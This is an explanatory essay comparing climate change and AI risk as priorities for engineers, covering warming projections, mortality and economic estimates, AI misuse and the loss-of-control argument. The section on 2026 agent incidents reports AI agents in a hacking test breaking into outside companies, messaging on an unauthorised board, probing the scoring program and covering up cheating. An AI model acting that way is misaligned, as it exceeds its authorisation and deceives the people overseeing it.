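# Climate change versus AI risk as priorities for engineers and technologists

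## Why are climate change and AI risk compared at all?

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth, which people cause mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. AI risk is the range of possible harms from artificial intelligence, from fraud, which already happens, to a future in which people cannot stop the machines they have built. The two have almost nothing in common scientifically, but people compare them because human activity drives both and both need engineers, who each have only one career. Technologists have argued in public about which should come first since at least 2015, and the general press took up the argument in the autumn of 2026.

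Sunlight heats the land and sea, which give off the energy as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide and methane absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down. When their concentration rises, less energy leaves the Earth than arrives, and the surface warms until the two balance again. Carbon dioxide matters most because people emit so much of it and a large part stays in the air for centuries, so emissions accumulate. The danger became a public matter in the United States on 23 June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that the greenhouse effect had arrived, a date cited in Common Dreams' *Trump, Nukes, AI, and Civilizational Suicide*. Work on the problem divides into mitigation, which reduces the causes of warming (such as replacing a coal plant with a solar farm), and adaptation, which reduces the damage (such as building a sea wall).

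AI risk is a looser term. Some of the harm is already happening. Swindlers clone voices, and automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others. Another worry is misuse for weapons. *AI could possibly end humanity*, by Broad and Metz, describes the fear that AI could help malicious people with no training make viruses or toxic substances. A third worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. In the scenario Broad and Metz report, companies make ordinary business decisions to give their systems more autonomy and connect them to the internet, then to power grids, stock markets and weapons, until one day a system does something nobody planned and resists being shut down. For now, they write, companies can still switch off a misbehaving system. The breadth of the term causes much confusion. People who rank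 AI above climate change usually mean loss of control, while those who reply that AI's real harms lie elsewhere usually mean fraud, bias or lost jobs.

### Terms

A global catastrophe kills or ruins a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible, as with a pandemic that killed one person in five. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as from an asteroid big enough to kill everyone. The two terms overlap in ordinary speech. Wenger (2026), in *Existential Risk*, treats nuclear war as an existential threat even if some people survive, because humanity might not regain its present level for thousands of years, or ever. On the stricter definition, a setback of thousands of years is a global catastrophe, and only a permanent one is existential. A person who cares most about permanent losses will therefore rank problems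 differently from a person who counts deaths. A problem can also be a risk factor, which makes another catastrophe more likely without directly causing it, as a drought would if it pushed two nuclear powers into war.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, which is higher than that of saving 50 people for certain. This measure can give great weight to tail risks, which are outcomes with a low probability and very large damage. In a typical example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, or a thousandth of the world's population.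 This figure is correct only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If the probability of extinction were 1% and mathematicians reduced it by a thousandth of its value, the expected number would be about 80,000. The calculation assumes a reduction, and whether mathematicians could achieve either one is an open question.

Marginal impact is the difference made by one more person or dollar, given what others already do. Gowers's figure of eight million lives is for a whole group of mathematicians. If a thousand of them did the work, the average share would be more than 8,000 lives each, but the next person to join might add almost nothing, because the good problems were taken, or a great deal, by bringing a skill the others lacked. The same applies to hiring. If a wind-turbine firm has fifty good applicants for one post, the person it hires contributes, in that post, only the difference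 between her work and what the runner-up would have done.

### How the comparison arose

On 11 August 2015 Bret Victor, a software designer who had worked on Al Gore's climate book *Our Choice*, posted on Twitter that worrying about sentient AI while the ice caps melt is "like standing on the tracks as the train rushes in" and worrying about lightning. The next day he invited start-up founders who liked to "disrupt" things to try disrupting the 401 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, up from about 280 before industrialisation. After a reader asked him for specifics, he wrote *What can a technologist do about climate change?*, a long survey of technical work in clean energy, in which he called the posts snarky and mildly regrettable.

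Victor's comparison of climate change to an oncoming train and AI risk to lightning implies that warming is certain and close, and that dangerous AI is a freak event. He made a separate complaint about his own industry, writing that most of its problem-solvers were assuming someone else would solve the climate. That complaint is about a shortage of people working on the problem, and it could be right even if dangerous AI were much more likely than he thought.

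For some years, ranking climate change first was close to the official position. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, called climate change "the defining issue of our time" in 2018. He is quoted in a forum post, *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work). The post accepts that his description was reasonable in 2018 but doubts that it still is, arguing that AI is at least as dangerous and will probably arrive much faster.

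Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, made a similar point to a far larger audience just after leaving Google to speak freely. He told Reuters on 5 May 2023, in an interview carried by Insurance Journal, that he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which was a huge risk too, but that AI "might end up being more urgent". He argued that it is easy to say what to do about climate change, because things will eventually be okay if we stop burning carbon, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do."

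*The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) quoted Hinton's words in full the following Monday, but dropped his hedges in its headline, which put AI above climate change, and in its summary of his message, which was that climate change "doesn't compare". Hinton did not say that. Urgency is about how soon the work has to start, which is separate from how much damage a problem will do. His point about remedies also doesn't clearly favor either field for an engineer, since a problem without a known solution needs people to find one, and a problem with a known solution needs a great many people to build it.

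On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that people on both sides still cite. It holds that the world should prioritize reducing the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. According to the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others shared it.

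The statement does not mention climate change, and the organisers seem not to have explained why. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists climate scientists among the signatories but gives no reason for the omission. The closest thing to an explanation is a comment about length from Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, reported by Meyer (2023) in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. Hendrycks said that longer statements can lose their core message and that "people might object to small details". Sympathetic readers guessed that the reason was tactical, either because climate was too divisive in American politics or because too many signatories would have objected to putting AI on a level with it. The words "such as" leave the list of risks open, so the statement does not imply that its signatories thought climate change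 a minor problem.

Bill McKibben, who had campaigned on the climate for decades, signed the statement. When Meyer asked why he would risk drawing attention away from climate change, McKibben replied that, having watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he was hopeful that "we might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion". Others rejected the statement because of that risk. Longterm Wiki summarises a study of people who disagreed with it, 36% of whom thought other priorities were more important, often citing climate change. That figure doesn't measure wider opinion, because it covers only those who disagreed. By the autumn of 2023 this had become an established objection. *Attention on existential risk from AI* collects several versions, including a warning from Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, that speculative predictions could crowd out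 nearer challenges.

The argument then stayed mostly among specialists and columnists. In April 2026, a column in the Taipei Times (2026) described both as big issues that the public neglects while it worries about smaller ones. On 4 September, The Spectator Australia published *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), which opens with a Russian drone attack on a Ukrainian petrol station. The drone's onboard chip selected the final target, and the attack killed three civilians. The writer complained that heatwaves and hosepipe bans had received far more coverage.

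Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that he did not want to take part in an industry-wide rush to build self-improving AI systems, which he feared would spiral out of control and destroy humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The public was primed for these warnings because agents built by OpenAI had attacked the software company Hugging Face that July. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and the company behind the Grok models had all called for slower development.

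Replies from the climate side came quickly. Bhattacharya and Bera, in *Our house is on fire*, the climate newsletter of the Indian newspaper Mint, conceded that odds of 10 to 25% for a collapse of civilisation deserve to be taken seriously, even though the numbers are unscientific, but argued that we should still fear climate change more. Other writers would not rank the two. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, a Los Angeles Times commentary from the end of September 2026, treats the extinction warnings as a distraction from lost jobs and the environmental damage from data centres. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change from apocalyptic talk about it. They say they have no expertise in AI, and they are as suspicious of predictions of AI doom as they are of predictions of climate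 doom.

Chico Harlan of the New York Times compared the two threats in an article that also appeared in The Star as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). He wrote it in the week when world leaders met at the United Nations and the Chinese and American presidents were due to discuss AI safety, but probably not climate change. In the Arabic edition, *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟*, he contrasts climate change, which has settled science and remedies already on the market, with the danger from AI, which is still mostly conjecture and has no remedy yet. Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, objects that climate change is already killing people. Harlan ends with Katherine Richardson, an Earth-system scientist in Copenhagen, who doubts that warming will follow a predictable course and fears that people could lose control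 of it too.

### What a person choosing a career is deciding

Someone choosing a career needs to ask which of the jobs she could get and do well would leave the world better off than if she had done something else. That is a narrower question than which problem is worse, which is what nearly everyone in this dispute argues about. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism (a movement that looks for the uses of time and money that do the most good), takes the narrower approach in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, an interview with Mounk, where he asks which of the careers open to him would let him have the biggest positive impact.

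The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one problem could do ten times as much damage as another and already has a thousand times as many skilled people working on it. If a newcomer's value falls in proportion to the number of people already working on a problem, she does a hundred times as much good on the smaller one. That advantage disappears if nobody working on the smaller problem knows what would help, which is roughly the situation Hinton described for AI.

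Jacob Tsimerman's case shows that such a decision depends on more than the size of the problem. In the summer of 2026 he received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving the field for AI safety. According to Gowers, he was very worried that AI could kill everyone, and he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. The second reason concerns his own prospects and would apply however likely extinction was. Tsimerman also admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably achieve far more than better mathematical theory. But his training is in mathematics, and what he can contribute depends on personal fit, meaning how well a person would do in a particular kind of work.

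Gowers had always worried more about the climate. He agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute without having made up his mind, because he did not know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high. Joining a panel is a much smaller step than changing profession. McKibben took a small step too. In *A human environmentalism*, his newsletter of October 2026, he still calls the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat that the world he was born into has faced, but he also thinks the dangers of AI are reason enough to shut it down, as far as anyone still can. He gave AI one issue of the newsletter and promised his readers that he would return to climate and energy in the next.

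## How much harm will climate change do, and how bad could it get?

Scientists estimate the harm by working out how much the Earth will warm and then what that warming will do to people. Estimates of warming have become fairly reliable, but estimates of the harm to people still differ by a factor of ten or more. There is the least evidence about the worst outcomes, which matter most to anyone comparing climate change with loss of control over AI.

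### Warming now and by 2100

The Earth is roughly 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Individual years fall above or below the trend, largely because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that releases heat from the ocean. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, recorded 1.55°C in 2024 and 1.43°C in 2025, according to news.at's *COP31* (2026). WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives 1.47°C for January to September 2026. A strong El Niño then helped push October to 1.75°C. *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (潘, 2026) reports that the European Union's Copernicus service now puts the chance of 2026 as a whole exceeding 1.5°C at more than 99%.

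In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments pledged to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. These limits refer to an average over decades, so one hot year does not breach them. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects that the long-term average will cross 1.5°C around 2030. When governments signed the agreement, scientists expected that to happen around 2045, according to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*.

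In 2025 people emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). In 2026 carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will probably fall by 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to solar and wind power and to the Iran conflict, which cut oil use. This doesn't yet mark a peak, because the estimate ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026), and total carbon dioxide emissions, which include deforestation, still rose.

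Even a real peak in emissions would not stop the warming, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Another five years at today's rate would add about 200 billion tonnes and raise the eventual peak temperature by around 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If governments keep their present policies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. Temperatures would keep rising after 2100. Both groups project 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for the next decade, and about 2.1°C if they also keep their longer-term promises to reach net-zero emissions.

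When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for around 4°C of warming, as Dawn reports. Commitments in the first five years after Paris took about a degree off the projections, according to La Opinión, but progress stalled around 2020. UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives three reasons for the lower projections: solar and wind power outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts, fossil fuel use grew more slowly than forecasters had expected, and climate policies had real effects. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because subsidies in Germany and China helped make solar panels cheap, and people then bought them in countries with weak climate policies. Some of the fall also comes from correcting old forecasts that assumed the world would burn more coal than it did.

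A year-to-year change of 0.1°C in projected warming means little. UNEP's projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but 0.1°C of that drop came from a change of method, according to the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Climate Action Tracker's projection rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C in 2026, mostly because the researchers updated their data.

### How many people will die?

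Extreme weather already kills many people. On WMO's preliminary estimate, heatwaves, droughts and wildfires in Europe caused more than 30,000 excess deaths in 2026, and a glacier collapse and floods in Nepal killed more than 1,300 people, according to Qazinform's *2026 set to rank among 4 warmest years on record, WMO says* (2026). Climate Action Tracker puts the European toll above 50,000. Climate change did not cause all of these deaths, because Europe had deadly heatwaves before. Excess deaths are deaths above the usual number for the season. To count the deaths that would not have happened without climate change, researchers have to compare the real world with a hypothetical cooler one.

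Projections rely on the same comparison. Researchers use past records of deaths and temperatures to work out how the death rate changes on hot and cold days. They apply that relationship to the temperatures climate models project for later decades, then subtract the deaths they would expect without the extra warming. The better studies also allow for adaptation, because a hot day kills fewer people in a city with air conditioning.

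Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, combined several such studies into a global figure. He surveyed 100 of them and kept three. Through their results he fitted a curve:

δ(T) = β₁T + β₂T²

T is the warming since pre-industrial times, δ is the proportional increase in the death rate, and β₁ and β₂ are coefficients fitted to the three studies. Because of the squared term, each further degree kills more people than the one before. At 4.1°C the death rate is 3.8% higher than it would be without warming.

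He then put the curve into DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. Warming of T raises the death rate d by a fraction δ(T), so a population L with birth rate b becomes L(1 + b − d[1 + δ(T)]) in the next period instead of L(1 + b − d). The extra deaths from 2020 to 2100 total 83 million on DICE's baseline path, which reaches 4.1°C by 2100, and 9 million on a path that stops at 2.4°C.

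Most of the difference comes late in the century. Below 2°C the model gives about 100,000 deaths a year, and at 4°C more than four million. People still quote the headline figure of 83 million deaths, although the world is no longer heading for the 4.1°C of warming it assumes. A straight line between Bressler's two results gives about 24 million deaths at 2.75°C, the middle of today's projections. Because his curve bends upwards, the model would probably give a lower figure.

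Bressler also estimated deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide, which is more useful to an engineer than the total. On the hotter path, a million extra tonnes emitted in 2020 cause 226 deaths by 2100, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, about what three and a half Americans emit in their lifetimes. On the cooler path, the same million tonnes cause 107 deaths. If the central estimate is right, a project that actually keeps a million tonnes out of the air saves roughly 100 to 200 lives this century.

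Bressler's estimates for the hotter path range from minus 171 to 678 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The low estimate would mean that warming saves lives on balance because fewer people die of cold. His totals are the net effect of temperature on deaths, including some benefit to cold regions, though people often describe them as heat deaths. They leave out infectious disease, war, food supply and floods, for which he found too few usable projections, so he thinks they are probably too low.

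The World Health Organization's best-known estimate, from a 2014 report, covers some of what he left out. It projects that climate change will cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050: 95,000 from undernutrition in children, 60,000 from malaria, 48,000 from diarrhoea and 38,000 from heat among the elderly. Over twenty years that comes to five million. This is far below 83 million, but the estimate stops in 2050, before Bressler's curve steepens, and heat is its smallest component. The two estimates are not independent, since the WHO report's heat projections are one of Bressler's three sources. The larger components depend heavily on how poor people will be, because children with enough food and a clinic nearby rarely die of malaria or diarrhoea in any climate.

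### Why do economists disagree so much?

Estimates of the economic damage differ even more, mainly because economists use two methods. In the bottom-up method, they add up separate estimates of the damage to crops, coasts, health and so on. In the top-down method, they compare national incomes in hotter and cooler years and use the pattern to predict how much income a warmer world would lose.

Bottom-up estimates tend to be low because they count any damage that nobody has studied as zero. The 2016 version of the DICE model puts the loss from 3°C of warming at only about 2% of world output. Bressler reviewed the studies behind that model's damage estimate and concluded that deaths made up less than 5% of it. When he added his own estimate of how deaths rise with warming, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide rose from $37 to $258. That result depends on his valuing a year of life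 at four times the average person's yearly consumption. At one times consumption, the damage would be $135 a tonne, and at sixteen times it would be $789.

Top-down estimates can catch damage that nobody thought to list, but economists have to assume how long the damage lasts. Suppose a hot year lowers income by 0.3%. If the economy recovers from each hot year, income after 75 of them is still only 0.3% lower than it would have been. If it never recovers, the losses compound to about 20%. Economists can't tell from the historical data which assumption is right. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-temperature relationship*, compared hundreds of versions of these models. Models in which heat lowers the level of income gave losses of 1 to 3% by 2100. Models in which heat lowers growth gave results ranging from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

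In December 2025, *Nature* retracted the most famous recent estimate of the economic damage from climate change. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) had concluded that past emissions had already committed the world to an income loss of 19% by mid-century, and that high emissions would raise the loss to 62% by 2100. Other economists found that faulty data for Uzbekistan accounted for much of the result. Without Uzbekistan, the loss in 2100 fell to 23%. A second critique showed that the paper had understated the uncertainty. The researchers' corrected analysis, which had not passed peer review at the time of the retraction, puts the mid-century loss at 17%, with a range of 6 to 31%. The corrected figure could turn out to be about right, but the original is not an established finding.

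Even under the high estimates of climate damage, the world would still be richer than it is today. If income per person grew by 2% a year for 75 years, people would be 4.4 times as rich as now, and a loss of 20% would leave them 3.5 times as rich. This is a serious argument against treating ordinary economic damage as a threat to civilisation. But it doesn't apply to a farmer in a hot country whose income never grew, and it assumes that growth continues, which it would not in the worst cases.

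### The worst cases

The range around Climate Action Tracker's 2.7°C exists partly because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Scientists express this as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. Each doubling has roughly the same effect, so the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is about

ΔT = S × log₂(C/278)

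where S is the sensitivity, C is the concentration in parts per million and 278 is the pre-industrial level. In 2025 the concentration was 426.8, according to 潘. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, put S at 3°C in 2021, with a 90% range of 2 to 5°C. If the concentration settled at 600 parts per million, a sensitivity of 3°C would give 3.3°C of warming, but a sensitivity of 5°C would give more than 5.5°C. The full effect takes centuries, so less of it would arrive by 2100. The tail risk from this source would remain even if everyone knew future emissions exactly.

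A second source of uncertainty is that warming can itself release greenhouse gases. In Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026), Ben Poulter, a researcher at Spark Climate Solutions, warns of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide from wetlands, wildfires and thawing permafrost. He wants better monitoring of these emissions so that governments can account for them in their plans.

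Some parts of the climate system also have tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change keeps going by itself. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal, Abrams and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for sixteen of them. Its best estimate of the threshold is about 1.5°C of warming for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and for tropical coral reefs, 3.5°C for the Amazon rainforest, and 4°C for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. The ranges are very wide, and the threshold for the Atlantic circulation could be anywhere from 1.4 to 8°C. Deforestation also lowers the Amazon's threshold, and Climate Action Tracker warns that 1.5°C combined with clearing is already enough to risk widespread loss of the forest.

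Most climate tipping points would bring slow or regional changes rather than a sudden global disaster. Greenland's ice would take one thousand to fifteen thousand years to melt. That would flood today's coastal cities, but people would have many generations to move. The Atlantic circulation is more worrying because it could collapse within decades, cooling northern Europe and shifting the tropical rains on which hundreds of millions of farmers depend. Dietz, Rising, Stoerk and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, estimated that tipping points raise the economic damage per tonne of carbon dioxide by about 25%, with a one-in-ten chance that they more than double it. Their model includes only effects that somebody had already quantified, so it is little help in judging the risk of a breakdown of society.

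Kemp, Xu, Depledge and colleagues (2022) address that gap in *Climate Endgame*. They argue that researchers have neglected the outcomes that matter most, and they cite a count showing that IPCC reports mention warming of 3°C or more much less often than its probability would justify. They give four reasons to take catastrophe seriously. Climate change contributed to past mass extinctions and to the fall of some earlier societies. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could strain many systems at once, so that a failed harvest, a debt crisis and a conflict make each other worse. And it could leave humanity too weak to recover from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war. They propose a research programme on these questions and do not claim that collapse is likely.

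Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, that research on climate impacts already relies heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Both sides have a point, since they are talking about different kinds of research. Thousands of studies model the effects of extreme temperatures on crops or floods. Very few examine how governments, banks and armies would respond to several such disasters at once, and such studies would be useful even at 2.7°C of warming.

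### Could warming cause human extinction?

Climate change looks extremely unlikely to cause human extinction directly. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, puts the chance below one in a million. John Halstead reached a similar conclusion in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), a book-length review of the evidence.

To cause human extinction, warming would have to make every region uninhabitable, including Canada, Scandinavia and Siberia. The human body cannot shed heat once the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, passes about 35°C. With severe warming, parts of the tropics and the Persian Gulf would exceed that limit on some days, and anyone without cooling could die. Cold regions would stay far below it. About 50 million years ago, the Earth was more than 10°C warmer than before industrialisation, and mammals lived near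 the Arctic, which shows that a much hotter planet can support large animals. But that warm climate developed far more slowly than today's warming, so the comparison is little reassurance about the number of deaths. Burning all the fossil fuel that people could plausibly extract would also not start a runaway process like the one that boiled away any oceans Venus once had.

People who worry about climate catastrophe mostly accept that heat alone probably would not kill everyone. They argue that warming could still lead to human extinction indirectly, through famine, migration and war. This would make warming a risk factor, meaning something that makes other catastrophes more likely.

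The first links in this chain rest on good evidence. *Temperature increase reduces global yields of major crops in four independent estimates* (Zhao, Liu, Piao et al., 2017) found that each degree of warming lowers global yields of maize by about 7% and wheat by 6%, if farmers do not adapt and extra carbon dioxide does not help the plants. Those losses are large, but better seeds and farming have raised yields by much more since 1960. Modern famines have also usually been caused by a bad harvest combined with a war or a government that blocked relief. The World Bank projected in 2021 that climate change could cause up to 216 million people to move within their own countries by 2050, but this is weak evidence that large numbers of refugees will bring down distant governments.

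The evidence on war is more contested. Mach, Kraan, Adger and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, questioned eleven experts who had disagreed in print. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3 to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They thought poverty and weak states mattered far more, but expected climate's influence to grow with warming. The usual example is Syria, where a severe drought preceded the civil war that began in 2011. Some researchers argue that climate change made the drought worse and drove farmers into restive cities. Others reply that the drought displaced far fewer people than this account assumes, and that there is little sign that the migrants started the protests.

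After that the chain is conjecture, and any probability for the whole of it is a guess. No one has data on how often crop failures and civil wars in poor countries lead to a war between nuclear powers, because it has never happened. No one knows how likely humanity would be to recover from such a war, either. Still, a water crisis could plausibly make war more likely among India, Pakistan and China, which all have nuclear weapons and draw on rivers that rise in the same mountains.

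Warming could add more existential risk by making nuclear war slightly more likely than by causing extinction directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a large nuclear war this century is 10%, that warming raises it to 11%, and that one such war in a hundred would lead to a permanent collapse. Warming would then add 1 in 10,000 to existential risk, a hundred times 80,000 Hours' upper bound on the risk of direct extinction. If warming raised the chance of war by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would add 1 in 1,000,000. Halstead tried several such calculations and struggled to get the total risk above 1 in 100,000, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at about 1 in 1,000. Better climate models would do little to close that gap, because most of it comes from uncertainty about what people would do to each other on a hotter planet.

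## How much harm could AI do, and how good is the evidence?

People have already lost money and medical care because of AI, and researchers have measured some of that damage well. The evidence is weaker for larger possible harms. Experiments and company reports provide evidence about misuse for weapons, and a handful of incidents in 2026 provide some about loss of control. The case that AI could cause human extinction rests mainly on an argument that nobody can yet test directly.

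### Harm that has already happened

Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The criminals had faked them all with AI. The worldwide cost of such fraud is hard to estimate because police tend to record the type of fraud but not the software used.

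Counts are better for AI-made sexual imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The charity can count only what its analysts find, so the true numbers are higher.

Some of the best measurements of harm from AI concern bias. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, which its designers used as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients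 chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs well, but its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. A central worry about far more capable systems is that their designers will also give them the wrong objective.

Harm to mental health is much harder to measure. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, and ChatGPT may have helped some. To find out, researchers would have to compare these people with similar people who never used it, much as climate researchers compare the real world with a hypothetical cooler one. There seems to be no estimate of total deaths from AI to compare with the World Health Organization's figure of 250,000 a year for climate change.

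### Misuse for cyber attacks and weapons

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for important decisions. Claude's output also included passwords that did not work, which slowed the hackers down. Outside security experts complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

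Biological weapons could do far more damage. Anthropic says it blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Researchers could use the same work to develop vaccines, so no one can tell from the request alone what the person intended.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material. The main measure, registered in advance, was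 how many people in each group completed the whole process. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it.

AI made no detectable difference to the main result. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the whole process that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. To detect a doubling of the success rate reliably, the researchers would have needed about 300 people in each group. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not let just anyone make a virus, but weak evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

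Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined the most extreme forms of AI misuse in a 2025 report summarised by Gulf News. They concluded that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards, though this could change if armed forces made AI part of the decision to launch. They thought AI could transform the design of new pathogens but still expected people to plan and carry out any attack. A catastrophe caused by misuse would not require anyone to lose control of an AI system.

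### What AI agents did in 2026

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code, over many steps. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the test led to the attack. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit flaws that the test's designers planted in virtual machines. The company had trained its models to be highly persistent, removed many of their safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. When tasks seemed impossible, the agents kept trying and eventually exploited real flaws in software outside the test.

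METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that most of the activity was aimed at figuring out how the test's scoring program worked. Breakthrough Journal reported that the agents also covered up cheating. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

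Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* lists three incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems, a similar breach at Meta and three cases at Google. The companies made all of these public between July and September.

These incidents are good evidence that agents can take harmful, unauthorised actions and that a company can be slow to notice. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, because the damage was limited and people were able to stop the agents. In the OpenAI case, the company had also told the agents to break into something as part of a hacking test, though not into Hugging Face.

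### The argument for loss of control

To get from a break-in at one company to a permanent catastrophe takes several further steps. The argument has many versions, which mostly come down to five premises:

1. Companies soon build AI systems that are far more capable than people.
2. These systems pursue goals, making and carrying out long plans.
3. Their goals diverge from what people want.
4. People fail to correct or stop them.
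5. The result is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

Companies are openly trying to build such systems. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI could soon automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Companies also have a commercial reason to build systems that pursue goals, since an agent that can finish a month's work alone is worth more to a customer than a chatbot that answers questions.

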